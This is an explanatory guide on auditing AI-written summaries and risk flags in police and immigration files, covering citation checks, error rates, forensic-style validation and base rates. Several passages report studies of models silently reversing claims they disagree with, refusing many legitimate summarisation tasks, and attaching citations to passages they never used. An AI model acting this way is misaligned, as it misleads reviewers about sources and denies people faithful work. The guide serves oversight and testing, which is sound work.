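A summary can confuse two people, as when the note records Rafael's 2019 arrest and the summary attributes it to Luis. This can easily happen when relatives share a surname or an address, or when "he" refers to several men in a long interview. A reviewer should trace every statement about a criminal record to a date of birth or a record number, because a name isn't enough to identify someone. The reviewer should mark the claim about Luis "unsupported", because the note contains nothing about whether police ever arrested him. If the agency searches and finds that Luis was arrested, it should cite that record as new evidence.

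A police file on a person mixes what witnesses said, what officers suspected and what courts decided, and a summary can easily attribute a claim to the wrong source or present an allegation as fact. For example, "his former wife accused him of violence" can become "he has a history of violence". Stanford researchers found similar errors in commercial tools for lawyers. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani et al., 2025) describes an answer from Westlaw's AI research tool which said that a federal appeals court had found a statute unconstitutional, when the defendant had argued this and the court had rejected the argument. In another answer, the tool presented a company's announcement about its own policy as the court's view. Both answers cited real cases, so a lawyer would have had to read the opinions to notice the errors.

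**A lost "not" or "may".** Dropping "not" reverses the statement about payment, and dropping "may" turns the caller's guess about the van into a fact. According to *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), automatic checkers have become better at catching reversed negatives and swapped names. A missing "may" is probably harder to notice, because every other word in the statement matches the passage.

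Reversals can also come from a model's training, which makes them less random than slips. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) wrote 940 pairs of short documents and asked models to summarise them. The documents in each pair were identical except for one central claim, which agreed with what models generally accept as true in one version and conflicted with it in the other. A good summary reports the claim as written, with or without a separate disclaimer. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced good summaries of about 99 per cent of the agreeable documents and 67 per cent of the conflicting ones. All the models in the study showed some gap, and changing the system prompt barely affected it for most of them.

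How the models failed matters as much as how often. Claude Sonnet refused to summarise 47 per cent of the conflicting documents on safety-related subjects, which a reader can see. One version of an open model, Tulu-3 70B, reported the opposite of the claim just as often, without saying so. The test documents presented false claims as the findings of large studies, so these rates do not carry over to police notes. But intercepts and interviews do contain rumours, slurs and conspiracy theories. If a man repeated a false story about a vaccine and the summary says he doubted it, the file misrepresents him, even though the summary is closer to the scientific truth. When the claims were subjective and the models had no firm prior view, at least 87 per cent of each model's plain summaries were faithful.

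The date in Luis's summary appears in the note, but the summary attaches it to the wrong event, which turns one remark into continuing conduct. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* lists changed quantities, reversed causes and events in the wrong order among the errors that automatic checkers still struggle to detect. A date can decide an immigration case, for example when the outcome depends on whether someone committed an offence before or after getting a visa.

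Omissions, such as a missing exculpatory fact, are hard to measure because someone has to decide what a fair summary would have included. *Faithful by Design* (2026) reports a test on summaries of clinical trials that GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote for different audiences. Annotators scored 51 pairs of sources and summaries from one (a clear violation) to three (fully faithful). Unsupported claims scored worst, averaging 1.55, while selective reporting averaged 2.71, so additions were a bigger problem than omissions in that test. But a trial report has a fixed structure and a declared main result, which make clear what a summary has to include. A tip has neither, and it may mention the one detail that clears a suspect only in passing.

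### Why a correct-looking citation is not enough

Some systems attach a reference to each sentence, often a link that opens the cited page. This saves the reviewer a search, but the reviewer still has to read the source. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article about AI and health information, separates three questions about a citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the intended use. If "smuggling" were linked to the officer's note, the source would exist but would not support the claim. Even an accurate sentence about Marta's remark might not be adequate grounds for an arrest. The article also mentions SourceCheckup, a test of medical answers in which valid links did not guarantee that the sources fully supported the answer, even when the model had searched for documents before writing.

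A model may also cite a passage it never used. Researchers call a citation faithful only if the passage both supports the statement and influenced the model in producing it. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) use the term post-rationalisation for cases where the model writes an answer from what it learned in training, then attaches a passage that looks suitable. RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means writing from retrieved documents.

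To test for this, they gave Command R+, a Cohere model trained to cite documents, a set of questions with five passages each. They then took a short phrase from the model's answer, such as "Emperor penguin", pasted it onto another passage and asked again. A careful reader would ignore the added phrase because it doesn't support any claim on its own. The model cited the doctored passage in 12 per cent of cases when the passage was random, 57 per cent when the search had returned it as relevant but the model had not originally cited it, and 55 per cent when the model had originally cited it for something else.

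Later work suggests that 57 per cent is too high as a general estimate. The original test counted only answers that repeated the chosen phrase. In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) scored every answer and added a control run on the same passages without the planted words. In the comparable version of the test, the open model Qwen2.5-7B followed the planted words in 9 to 15 per cent of cases on three sets of Wikipedia questions, and in 3 per cent on a set drawn from the wider web. Because this model is much smaller than Command R+, it is unclear how much of the drop comes from the better method. Three versions of Qwen2.5-7B, further trained by rewarding correct answers, cited no more faithfully.

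The planting test shows that a citation can follow a few matching words, but it doesn't show where the answer came from. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) tested this by changing a fact, often a date, everywhere it appeared in the passages and asking the question again. An answer that gave the altered fact came from the passages, and one that gave the original fact came from the model's memory. Across six small open models, between 1.2 and 15.7 per cent of the answers that could be classified came from memory. In the four larger models, 89 to 100 per cent of the answers from memory still carried a citation, about the same share as the answers from the passages.

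The rate generally rose with model size within one family, but all six models are far smaller than the leading commercial ones, so the figures are a poor guide to those. In about a quarter of its cases, the largest model in that family produced a more helpful answer for a reviewer, which included the altered date, the date learned in training and a warning that the source seemed wrong.

A statement is supported if the interview note fully backs it, however the model arrived at it. Unfaithful citation does harm mainly when it makes a statement look better supported than it is. Three references after one sentence look like three sources in agreement, but the model may have taken the statement from one of them and attached the others because they share a few words. The model may also have learned in training, from a newspaper report, that police had charged a man. It could then write that he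 faced charges and cite an interview in which a neighbour mentioned only "the trouble he had", and the reader would believe that the neighbour knew about the charges. A reviewer who opens every reference and copies out the words that support the statement will catch both problems.

### Error rates for summarising and for remembering

Published error rates for language models cover different tasks, so agencies and their critics can both choose a figure that suits them. A model that summarises a supplied text can depart from it, and a reviewer can see where. A model that answers from memory has no supplied text, so its errors are false statements about the world. A model that searches for documents first can make either kind of error, and can also pick the wrong document.

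The UK Home Office ran the test closest to an official assessment of a person. Its caseworkers decide asylum claims partly on interviews whose transcripts can exceed 50 pages. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes a tool that uses a language model to condense these transcripts. The department tried it in two offices during 2024, in two eight-week phases. In the first phase 60 caseworkers used the tool, in the second 45 did, and in each phase 15 worked without it. Those with the tool reviewed transcripts 23 minutes (32 per cent) faster on average.

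Technical specialists reviewed every summary for accuracy before caseworkers saw any, and withdrew 9 per cent because of errors or missing information. That rate is per summary, so it doesn't show how many statements were wrong. The Home Office also did not break it down by type of error, so a missing detail about a hospital visit would count the same as a false admission of a crime.

The department also compared samples of decisions and found that the tool had no apparent effect on their quality. However, the caseworkers received only summaries that specialists had already passed, so the trial could not show what happens when an inaccurate one reaches the person deciding. In a survey, about six of the 26 users who gave usable answers (23 per cent) were not fully confident in the summaries. The designers left out references to the transcript to keep the pilot simple, and some caseworkers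 said they saved little time as a result. Anyone checking such a summary may have to search 50 pages or more for each statement.

It is unclear how far the department has since gone. In a ministerial answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*, the government said it had not yet rolled out the summary tool. A 2026 legal opinion, reported by the immigration-law site EIN, treats the tool as in use and objects that it writes new text for the decision-maker instead of indexing the transcript. An asylum seeker's lawyer should therefore ask in each case whether the tool was used. *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026), by the campaign group Open Rights Group, adds that interviews with people whose first language isn't English are also at risk of being misinterpreted. The published evaluation did not test this. It compared outcomes only for the most common nationality and found no significant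 difference.

Tools that search before answering have a worse record, though much of the evidence is old. Magesh and colleagues put 202 legal questions to three commercial research products between March and May 2024. They registered the questions in advance so that they could not pick the ones that produced errors, and counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on more than one question in six, and Westlaw's tool on one in three. *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (LLRX, 2026) reports that GPT-4, working without a search, hallucinated on 43 per cent. Another 2026 article on LLRX, a law-research site, advises caution because the products have changed since the study. The kinds of error it found are still useful as a checklist, but an advocate should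 not present the percentages as current.

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, tested AI assistants on questions about the news. In its *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), journalists from 22 organisations in 18 countries judged more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of the answers, serious sourcing problems in 31 per cent and major inaccuracies in 20 per cent. ASIS, an association of security professionals, notes that some answers presented opinion or satire as fact. The study is relevant when an officer has looked something up with an assistant, as someone did before the West Ham match entered the police report, but it is a poor guide to how well a tool summarises a single interview.

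Tests of memory are even further removed from summaries. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) contains 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. Its score rewards correct answers, penalises wrong ones and treats an admission of ignorance as neutral. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs the current edition, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Its "hallucination rate" is easy to misread because it covers only the questions that the model did not get right. It is the share of those questions that the model answered wrongly, rather than answering partially or declining to answer.

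Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the best overall score, 67, and answers 79 per cent of the questions correctly. These figures imply that it is wrong on about 12 per cent and gives a partial answer or none on about 9 per cent, which would make its hallucination rate about 57 per cent. Two of Google's Gemini 4 models have a rate of 4 per cent. They seldom guess, which would be valuable in a tool that officers use to look things up. None of these figures measures how often a model misreports an interview note it has been given.

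Artificial Analysis also runs a benchmark that is much closer to a reviewer's work, using 120 tasks from the legal-software company Harvey. Graders compare each piece of work with the task's source documents, and a model gets no credit for a task if its work contains a single material hallucination, even if everything else is right. People in the *Averaging Bias* study failed to apply this strict rule.

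### How small rates add up

Suppose an assessment contains 25 statements, each with a 2 per cent chance of being unsupported, and that errors occur independently. The chance that all 25 are supported is 0.98²⁵, or about 60 per cent, so there is about a 40 per cent chance that at least one is unsupported. For *n* statements and an error rate *p*, this chance is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 100 statements at the same error rate, it rises to 87 per cent. With 25 statements and an error rate of 0.5 per cent, it is still 12 per cent.

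The same formula can give the error rate per statement from the share of summaries that contain a mistake. If the Home Office summaries had contained 25 statements each, an error rate of 0.4 per cent per statement would have put a mistake in 9 per cent of them. An agency can therefore truthfully claim that its tool gets more than 99 per cent of statements right while one summary in eleven contains a mistake. For the same reason, longer answers are more likely to contain a mistake. Of the three legal products in the Stanford study, Westlaw's gave the longest answers, averaging 350 words, and the researchers thought this partly explained why it hallucinated more than the other two.

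Errors are seldom independent. If a search returns the record of another man with Luis's name, every statement drawn from that record will be wrong. Clustered errors affect fewer assessments but do more damage to each one. At the same 2 per cent rate, the average is still one unsupported statement for every two assessments. But the chance that an assessment contains at least one error could be as low as 2 per cent, if all 25 statements always went wrong together, or as high as 50 per cent, if no assessment ever contained more than one error. When a reviewer finds one bad statement, it is therefore worth checking the others from the same source next.

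These calculations do not identify which statement is wrong. A 40 per cent chance of an error somewhere in Luis's file does not make it 40 per cent likely that the smuggling allegation is false, and an advocate who argues that it does will be easy to rebut. The figure is a reason to check all 25 statements.

### Whether a second model can do the checking

Checking 25 statements by hand may take an hour or more, so an agency that produces thousands of summaries will want to automate this. The usual program gives a second model the source and one statement at a time, and prompts it to determine whether the source supports the statement.

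The *Averaging Bias* study tested how well open models check statements against sources in news and similar texts, comparing their verdicts with a person's on 492 sentences. The most accurate model disagreed with the person on 10 to 14 per cent of sentences, depending on the collection, and the least accurate on up to 29 per cent. These are not the strongest models available, and larger ones may do better.

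Even with the better figure, most of the statements a checker flags will be sound when errors are rare. Suppose 100 assessments contain 25 statements each, and 50 of the 2,500 statements are unsupported. If the checker is wrong 10 per cent of the time on both supported and unsupported statements, it will catch 45 of the 50 and miss five. It will also flag 245 supported statements, so only about one flag in six will be right. A person who follows up every flag still has to read only 290 statements instead of 2,500. This helps only if someone does follow them up and nobody treats the other 2,210 as verified.

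The errors an automatic checker misses are unlikely to be random. Such checkers are weakest on quantities, causes and the order of events, where errors in a file on a person can be serious but hard to notice. Abbas and colleagues tested a standard checker on answers that their models had given from memory. The altered passages did not contain the dates given from memory, yet the checker did no better than chance at telling these answers from ones based on the passages. For one model, it rated the answers from memory as better supported on average. Three other checkers of the same type also failed. All four were small programs that judge whether one text follows from another. A leading language model might have noticed the mismatch.

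An ordinary text search can do part of this check without a model, by looking in the sources for every name, date and number in the assessment. It would catch an invented date, but it would pass "3 March" and "2019" because both appear in the note about Luis. Someone would still have to read the note to see what they refer to.

A second model is a poor check on mistakes that both models tend to make. If the model that wrote the summary interprets *mueve gente* ("moves people") as an accusation of smuggling, another copy of it will probably do the same. A model from a different developer is a better choice, though it may share the assumption if it was trained on much the same text. Magesh and colleagues graded every answer from the legal tools by hand rather than let the tools check themselves, because they held that the work needs a person who can read the legal authorities.

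The case for using a checker is strongest where statements would otherwise go unchecked. A special advocate with thousands of pages of closed material and a few days to prepare cannot trace every statement. The advocate could ask which statements the checker flagged and follow those up first. In the remaining time, they could trace by hand the statements about identity, dates and who made each allegation, including those the checker did not flag.

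## Ask for the system's measured error rate

Checking a summary line by line takes time and a surviving source. Luis's lawyer may lack the source if the agency has deleted the tip, or the time if the file runs to thousands of pages, and a risk flag has no source passage to check. In these cases the reviewer has to ask how often the system errs, and someone has to test it to find out. Forensic examiners testified for decades before scientists pressed them for such tests, and the methods developed in that dispute are a good guide for testing language models.

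### How forensic science learned to prove a method

Examiners who compared fingerprints, bullets or bite marks used to tell juries that two samples matched, and offered their training and experience as proof. The National Academy of Sciences' *Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States* (2009) concluded that "little rigorous systematic research" had validated the basic premises of many of these disciplines. Judicature's *How trial judges should think about forensic science evidence* describes the report as a shock to the criminal justice system.

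The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a group of scientists and engineers who advised President Obama, reviewed more than 2,000 papers for *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016). The council distinguished two kinds of validity that witnesses tended to confuse. A method has foundational validity if studies have shown it to be repeatable (the same examiner reaches the same answer twice), reproducible (different examiners agree) and accurate. It has validity as applied if the examiner in the case carried it out properly and did not overstate the result. The council held that experience cannot replace the studies. Examiners can compare prints for decades without learning which of their matches were wrong.

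Both questions apply to the sentence about Luis. An agency may have good evidence that its model summarises short English tips accurately, but that evidence has little bearing on the sentence if an officer ran a newer version on a tip in Spanish.

### Blind tests on prints of known origin

Researchers measure fingerprint examiners' error rates by giving them pairs of prints whose true source only the researchers know. The National Institute of Justice, the US Justice Department's research agency, calls this a black-box study because it measures the examiners' conclusions without considering how they reached them. This method suits language models because their internal calculations are too complicated for anyone to follow in a particular case.

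In the best-known study, which the FBI and the non-profit Noblis published in 2011, 169 examiners each compared about 100 pairs of prints. They declared a false match in 0.1 per cent of the comparisons between prints from different people, and wrongly excluded 7.5 per cent of the true matches. *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions* (Hicklin, Richetelli et al., 2025) reports a follow-up study that used prints returned by a search of the FBI's current, much larger database. Its 156 examiners gave 14,224 responses. On prints from different people, 0.2 per cent of the responses were false matches, and one participant made most of them.

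That percentage depends on which answers the researchers count. Examiners can also answer that a comparison is inconclusive or that a print has no value, and they did so for about 30 per cent of the pairs from different people. Among the definite answers, the rate of false matches was closer to 0.3 per cent. A flagging system that leaves difficult files unscored can lower its error rate in the same way, so an agency should also report how often its system gave no score.

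CSAFE (2025), a forensic-statistics centre at Iowa State University, summarises a study that tested the computer search as well as the examiners. The examiners made no false matches, and they missed only two true ones when the search had returned the right candidate. But they found no match for 41 per cent of the test prints, even though the source of every print was in the database. Nearly all of these misses must therefore have occurred because the search did not return the right person. An agency that tests its model only on prepared documents will overlook the same weakness, because in daily use a search often selects what the model reads.

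A test only estimates the error rate, and the true rate may be higher. PCAST therefore published an upper limit beside each observed rate. Examiners in the 2011 study made six false matches in 3,628 definite answers on non-matching pairs, or one in 604, and PCAST put the upper limit at one in 306. For a study in Miami-Dade, Florida, the observed rate was one in 24 and the limit one in 18. When French Lee's lawyer challenged fingerprint evidence in New Jersey, he or she gave the two upper limits as the error rates. An advocate should quote the observed rate and the limit together, since an opponent could otherwise look up the omitted figure and cite it in reply.

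In *State v. French G. Lee* (2026), the New Jersey Supreme Court unanimously held that a trial judge should have assessed whether fingerprint comparison was reliable before admitting it. Fingerprints were the only evidence linking Lee to two burglaries of a restaurant, and the judge had admitted them without a hearing because New Jersey courts had accepted such evidence for over 100 years. The Supreme Court ordered a hearing on the method's reliability and recalled a retired appellate judge, Carmen Messano, to conduct it between September 2026 and March 2027. The justices offered no view on the outcome. PCAST had earlier found fingerprint comparison valid in principle, but with more false positives than many jurors would expect. An agency that defends its summariser by citing two years of use without complaint is making the same argument as the prosecutors in Lee's case, with a much shorter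 history to support it.

### DNA software and facial recognition in court

Courts have also had to judge software whose output nobody can check by eye. When several people leave skin cells on one object, laboratories use programs to estimate how well a suspect's DNA fits the mixture. In *United States v. Gissantaner* (Sixth Circuit, 2021), police had found a pistol in a chest belonging to Gissantaner's roommate. The program STRmix estimated that one of three people had contributed only 7 per cent of the DNA on the pistol, about eight or nine cells. It calculated that the DNA result was 49 million times more likely if Gissantaner was a contributor than if he was not.

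The trial judge excluded this evidence. According to Duke Law's *Amicus brief in Gissander* (2020), the judge's main concern was that the state police laboratory had not properly validated the software for samples this complex. The appeals court reversed the decision. To assess the method in general, it relied on a study of DNA from 300,000 people known not to have contributed to a mixture. STRmix wrongly pointed towards including them about 1 per cent of the time, mostly with low ratios. To assess the method's use in this case, the court looked at the laboratory's own tests. In one test mixture, the smallest contributor had left 4 per cent of the DNA and only 10 picograms, compared with 49 picograms on the pistol.

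Luis's lawyer can use the second half of this reasoning. If an agency has tested its summariser on one-page tips in English, the lawyer should ask which test file most resembles a Spanish tip that repeats what a coworker said. The judges treated gaps in the laboratory's presentation of its data as matters for cross-examination. A person excluded from a closed hearing cannot cross-examine, so the tribunal has more reason to insist on the complete results.

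Vendors also change software after testing it. In the New Jersey Appellate Division's *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), prosecutors used a rival program, TrueAllele, to link a murder defendant to a revolver and a ski mask. Its maker cited more than thirty validation studies, but Upturn, a group that campaigns for fairness in the use of technology, told the court that the version used in Pickett's case was newer than all of them. The judges held that a defendant who shows a particular need can have an expert examine a program's source code under an order protecting the company's secrets.

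The judges pointed to FST, a DNA program that New York City's medical examiner developed. According to Upturn, a defence expert who examined FST's code found that it did not implement the methods used in its validation studies. The judges also mentioned coding errors in STRmix, whose developers replied in STRmix (2021) that the briefs contained some incorrect information about their program.

An expert can learn less from a language model's source code than from the code of a conventional program such as TrueAllele, which analyzes DNA evidence. TrueAllele has about 170,000 lines, and its inventor estimated that one person would need eight and a half years to read them, but a programmer can follow each line. No expert can read the billions of numbers inside a language model and work out whether it will interpret *mueve gente* ("moves people") as smuggling. The surrounding code is still worth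 requesting because it usually contains the standing instructions and search rules, but an expert will learn more by running the same version of the system on test files.

Police use of facial recognition is closer to their use of language models, since the result is often a lead that prosecutors never show a jury. *A hollow victory in fight to bring transparency* (Route Fifty, 2024) reports that police identified Francisco Arteaga through such a search after a 2019 phone shop robbery and had little other evidence. In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), the New Jersey Appellate Division ruled that he was entitled to 13 items about the search, including the software's version and source code, its error rates and how its makers had calculated them, every edited copy of the photograph that police submitted, and the list of candidates.

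The New Jersey Supreme Court narrowed this disclosure requirement in *State v. Tybear Miles* (2026). It held that defendants are not automatically entitled to the 13 items and must prove a particular need to obtain source code. But the prosecution must identify the tool and its version, provide documentation of its error rates, and disclose how police used it. The court expects this to be the minimum in most cases.

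A published error rate may not describe a particular search, as the evidence against Miles shows. Police investigating a murder ran facial recognition on a photograph from Instagram. One search ranked Miles eighth of ten possible matches, while another returned images of him in the first five places. Michael King, a biometrics expert who filed a brief, explained that police may set a low threshold so that the search always returns a full list. Error rates measured with a strict threshold would not apply to such a search. Similarly, testing a summariser with one prompt may reveal little about what it does when an analyst adds "identify any crimes".

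### Designing a test for a summariser or a flagging system

Testers should run the whole system as officers use it, including the search, the prompts and the settings. They should draw files at random from the agency's real work and leave out any that the developers used while writing the prompt. Files that a vendor picks tend to lack the spelling mistakes, second-hand stories and shared names found in real tips.

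Before anyone runs the model, two experienced readers should separately list the facts that a fair summary of each file must contain and the points the file leaves uncertain. They then resolve any disagreements and write down the agreed answer. For the woman's tip, the correct answer would be that *mueve gente* is ambiguous and that she heard the claim from a coworker. A summary that chose either meaning would be wrong.

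Graders then check each statement against the source without knowing whether a person or a model wrote it, or which version of the model. One of the complaints in Lee's case was that the examiner who verifies a fingerprint match already knows the first examiner's conclusion. The organisers can also test the graders by planting known errors in some summaries. If the graders catch eight of ten planted errors, and real errors are about as easy to spot, there are probably a quarter more real errors than the graders counted.

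Testers check a risk flag against what the person went on to do, but the flag itself can change that. If ICE's Hurricane Score gave a man a five and officers watched him closely as a result, he had fewer chances to abscond, and an accurate score could look like a mistake. Testers can reduce the problem by scoring files from before the agency had the tool, although the police and the population may have changed since then. They should count missed threats separately from false alarms, because a system can avoid almost all false alarms by flagging almost nobody. The value of a flag also depends on how rare real threats are.

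Testers should also run each file through the system about ten times. Repeated runs help show whether the system misreads a file consistently, which a better prompt might correct, or only occasionally, which a single run could miss. When testers calculate how much evidence they have, ten runs of the same file count as one case.

### What the numbers allow an agency to claim

A system may still make errors even if graders check 300 statements and find none. If its true error rate were 1 per cent, the chance of getting all 300 right would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. By convention, a test rules out any rate that would make its result that unlikely, so this one rules out rates above about 1 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, but it can't rule out half a per cent. Dividing three by the number of statements checked gives a quick estimate of this limit for any test that finds no errors.

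When the graders find errors, the range also has a lower end above zero. Six errors in 200 statements is a rate of 3 per cent, with a 95 per cent range of about 1.1 to 6.4 per cent. If the true rate were 1.1 per cent, six or more errors would turn up only about one time in 40. If it were 6.4 per cent, six or fewer would be equally rare.

| Errors found | Statements checked | Observed rate | True rate at 95% confidence |
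|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 0% | up to about 10% |
| 0 | 300 | 0% | up to about 1% |
| 0 | 3,000 | 0% | up to about 0.1% |
| 6 | 200 | 3% | about 1.1% to 6.4% |
| 60 | 2,000 | 3% | about 2.3% to 3.8% |

An agency that advertises 99.9 per cent accuracy needs to test about 3,000 statements and find no errors to support the claim. The observed rate is the same in the last two rows, but the larger test gives a much narrower range.

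These figures assume that errors are independent. If the 300 clean statements come from 12 summaries of 25 statements each, and errors always come in clusters, the testers effectively have 12 observations. Twelve clean summaries are compatible with errors in up to 22 per cent of all summaries. Testers learn more from checking a few statements in each of many files than many statements in each of a few, so a reviewer should ask for the number of files as well as the number of statements.

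A single error rate also counts a wrong bus number the same as a falsely reported arrest. The testers should decide in advance which errors could change a decision about a person, such as a mistaken identity, a dropped "not" or an invented offence, and report those separately. Serious errors are rarer, so measuring them requires a larger test.

### Results for each language and ethnic group

A system can have a low overall error rate and still work badly for one group. Suppose that four of the six errors were among 50 statements from Spanish tips and two were among 150 from English ones. The Spanish error rate would be 8 per cent, with a range of about 2 to 19 per cent, and the English rate just over 1 per cent. Fifty statements are too few to measure the difference well. Testers should therefore include more files from small groups than a random draw would, then adjust for this when they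 calculate the overall rate.

Canada's Supreme Court has held that the federal prison service has a legal duty to look into this kind of problem. Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis (Indigenous) prisoner, challenged psychological and statistical tools that the service used to assess his risk of reoffending and psychopathy. A high-risk label can lead to segregation and reduce a prisoner's chance of parole, according to York University's *Ewert v Canada* (2018). Researchers had developed and tested the tools on mostly non-Indigenous people. The service said in 2005 that it would research the question but never completed the work, according to the Yellowhead Institute (2018), an Indigenous-led research centre.

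In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), seven of the nine judges of the Supreme Court of Canada declared that the service had broken its statutory duty to take "all reasonable steps" to ensure that its information about prisoners was accurate. The service broke this duty because it knew of serious doubts about the tools and kept using them without finding out whether the doubts were justified. The evidence did not establish that the tools overstated the risk posed by Indigenous prisoners, and Ewert's constitutional claims failed.

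The ruling interprets a Canadian statute on prisons, so it doesn't bind ICE or the Home Office. Its reasoning still applies to a summariser that an agency has tested in English and uses on Spanish tips. Ewert could not have run a study of hundreds of prisoners himself, but the prison service had the records to do so. If a lawyer can give a plausible reason why a tool would work worse for her client's group, and the agency has never tested for this, a tribunal should not treat the overall error rate as evidence about that client.

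### Where the comparison with fingerprints fails

Errors are harder to count in a model's summaries than in fingerprint comparisons, where the examiner chooses from a few answers and each pair of prints either has the same source or doesn't. A model can summarise one tip in thousands of acceptable ways. Checking a summary statement by statement turns much of the grading into yes-or-no questions, but graders will still disagree about some statements and, more often, about omissions. The testers should therefore publish how often the graders disagreed before they discussed their marks. If two graders disagree about 10 per cent of statements, an agency can't credibly claim an error rate of 1 per cent without explaining how it resolved those disputes.

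A vendor can replace a model overnight, whereas an examiner's skill changes slowly. Upturn's objection in Pickett's case would then apply to every test the agency had run. The agency can require the vendor to keep the version fixed and to announce changes. It should also hold back a set of files with agreed answers and run a fresh test whenever anyone changes the model, the prompt or the search. Even adding "be concise" to the prompt might remove the words that attribute a claim to a coworker. The fresh test has to be large enough to distinguish a real change in the error rate from chance. If an update doubled the rate from 1 to 2 per cent, testers who checked 300 statements before and after would expect three errors and then six, a difference that could easily be chance.

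Secrecy is the hardest problem, because an intelligence agency can't release its informants' tips. By contrast, fingerprint researchers can publish their results, and the examiners' responses from a 2025 study are public (To and Cuellar 2026, *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025*). Outsiders can test a commercial model on invented tips, but someone who invents a tip knows what it means, and the meaning of real tips is often unclear.

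A watchdog with security clearance could select real files for the test, keep the agreed answers from the developers and choose the graders. The agency could then publish the counts, the definitions of error, the system version tested and the results by language without disclosing any file. In a closed hearing, the judge and the special advocate should be able to read the full test report. If the agency offers only an unpublished assurance that the system is accurate, the tribunal has no measured error rate to rely on.

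### Measuring the analysts as well

Agencies can fairly reply that hardly anyone measures their analysts' error rates either. The West Midlands report suggests that those rates could be high, since the inspectors connected only one of the report's eight inaccuracies with Copilot. If analysts make four unsupported statements in every 100 and a model makes two, a tribunal that rejects the model's summaries in favour of the analysts' will have worse evidence. The Sixth Circuit accepted a similar argument when it quoted a description of DNA software as "a major improvement over purely subjective interpretation".

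But the reply assumes a result that nobody has measured. The analysts' error rate might be higher or lower than the model's. If a test showed that analysts do worse than the model, a tribunal would have a reason to trust the analysts less, but the model's error rate would not change.

A fair comparison would give analysts and the model the same files, with the analysts getting their normal time and usual supervisor's check. Officers should also review the model's drafts as they do in practice, because the signed version is what reaches a court. The same blind graders would then mark both sets. To have a good chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 4 and 2 per cent, the testers would need roughly 1,100 statements from each side, and more if errors come in clusters. This is a lot of work, but an agency that processes thousands of tips already has the material.

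The comparison should also cover which errors recur. In the 2025 fingerprint study, no two examiners made the same false match, so an independent second examiner would probably have caught each one. An analyst who misunderstands *mueve gente* may harm the people in her own caseload, but a model could make the same mistake in every Spanish tip the agency receives.

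## Work out what a risk flag proves

The chance that a flagged person is a threat depends on both the error rate and the base rate, which is how common real threats are among the people the agency screened. Even a carefully measured error rate is therefore not enough to calculate that chance.

### One system, two groups

Suppose a system flags 90 per cent of real threats and 1 per cent of people who are not threats (its false positive rate). An agency runs it on a million travellers, then on 1,000 people whom investigators have already picked out. Each group contains 100 real threats.

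| | A million travellers | 1,000 people already under investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Real threats flagged | 90 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Other people flagged | 9,999 of 999,900 | 9 of 900 |
| All flags | 10,089 | 99 |
| Share of flags that are right | 0.9% | 91% |

The likelihood ratio gives the same answers without a table. It is the rate at which the system flags real threats divided by the rate at which it flags everyone else, here 90 per cent divided by 1 per cent, or 90. Multiplying the odds before the flag by this ratio gives the odds after it. If one person in ten is a threat, the odds are 1 to 9 before the flag and 90 to 9 after it, which is 10 to 1, or a probability of about 91 per cent. If one person in 10,000 is a threat, the odds are 1 to 9,999 before the flag and 90 to 9,999 after it, which is about 1 to 111, or a probability of about 0.9 per cent.

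An agency could truthfully call this system 99 per cent accurate, because it classifies 989,991 of the million travellers correctly, but a system that flagged nobody would be 99.99 per cent accurate. The chance that a flagged traveller is harmless is over 99 per cent. It is also a common mistake to put that chance at 1 per cent because the system flags only 1 per cent of harmless people.

If one traveller in 10,000 is a threat, a flag must have a likelihood ratio of 9,999 to make the flagged traveller as likely as not to be a threat. Even a system that caught every threat would need a false positive rate of about 0.01 per cent. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate was no higher, testers would have to run the system on about 30,000 harmless people without one false flag.

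### Which base rate to use

Judges will seldom know the base rate, but they can ask whom the agency screened and what happened to the people it flagged before. If 500 earlier flags from the same system and the same kind of source led to 20 confirmed threats, about 4 per cent were right, and judges don't need the formula. Without such records, a tribunal can try several base rates. With a likelihood ratio of 90, a flag is right 91 per cent of the time if one person in ten is a threat, 48 per cent if one in 100 is, and 8 per cent if one in 1,000 is. The flag can't settle a decision that would change within the plausible range of base rates.

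The likelihood ratio can also differ between groups. A harmless man who collects strangers at five in the morning looks much more like a smuggler than the average resident. If the system wrongly flags 20 per cent of such men, the ratio for that group falls to 4.5. If one in ten of the group is a smuggler, a flag would then be right a third of the time. An agency that has measured false flags only among ordinary travellers therefore doesn't know how strongly a flag on Luis suggests that he is a smuggler.

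### Two flags from one tip

If a second system with the same error rates also flags a traveller, multiplying the odds by 90 again is justified only if the two systems make their mistakes independently. In that case, the second would flag 81 of the 90 threats that the first caught and about 100 of the 9,999 harmless people it flagged. The second flag would raise the chance that a traveller was a threat from 0.9 per cent to about 45 per cent.

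Now suppose that both systems read the same tip. If the tip is false, it will probably mislead both, so the second will flag nearly all the same harmless people. At worst, the second flag adds nothing and the chance stays at 0.9 per cent. If the second system instead agrees with 95 per cent of the correct flags and half of the wrong ones, its likelihood ratio among people already flagged is 1.9, and the chance rises only to 1.7 per cent.

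Luis's file could easily contain this mistake. The summary includes a smuggling allegation, the recommended category is human smuggling, the case-management entry repeats both, and another agency may open a file because of that entry. All four would rest on one woman's account of what a coworker told her. A reviewer should trace every flag to its source documents and count flags that share a source as one.

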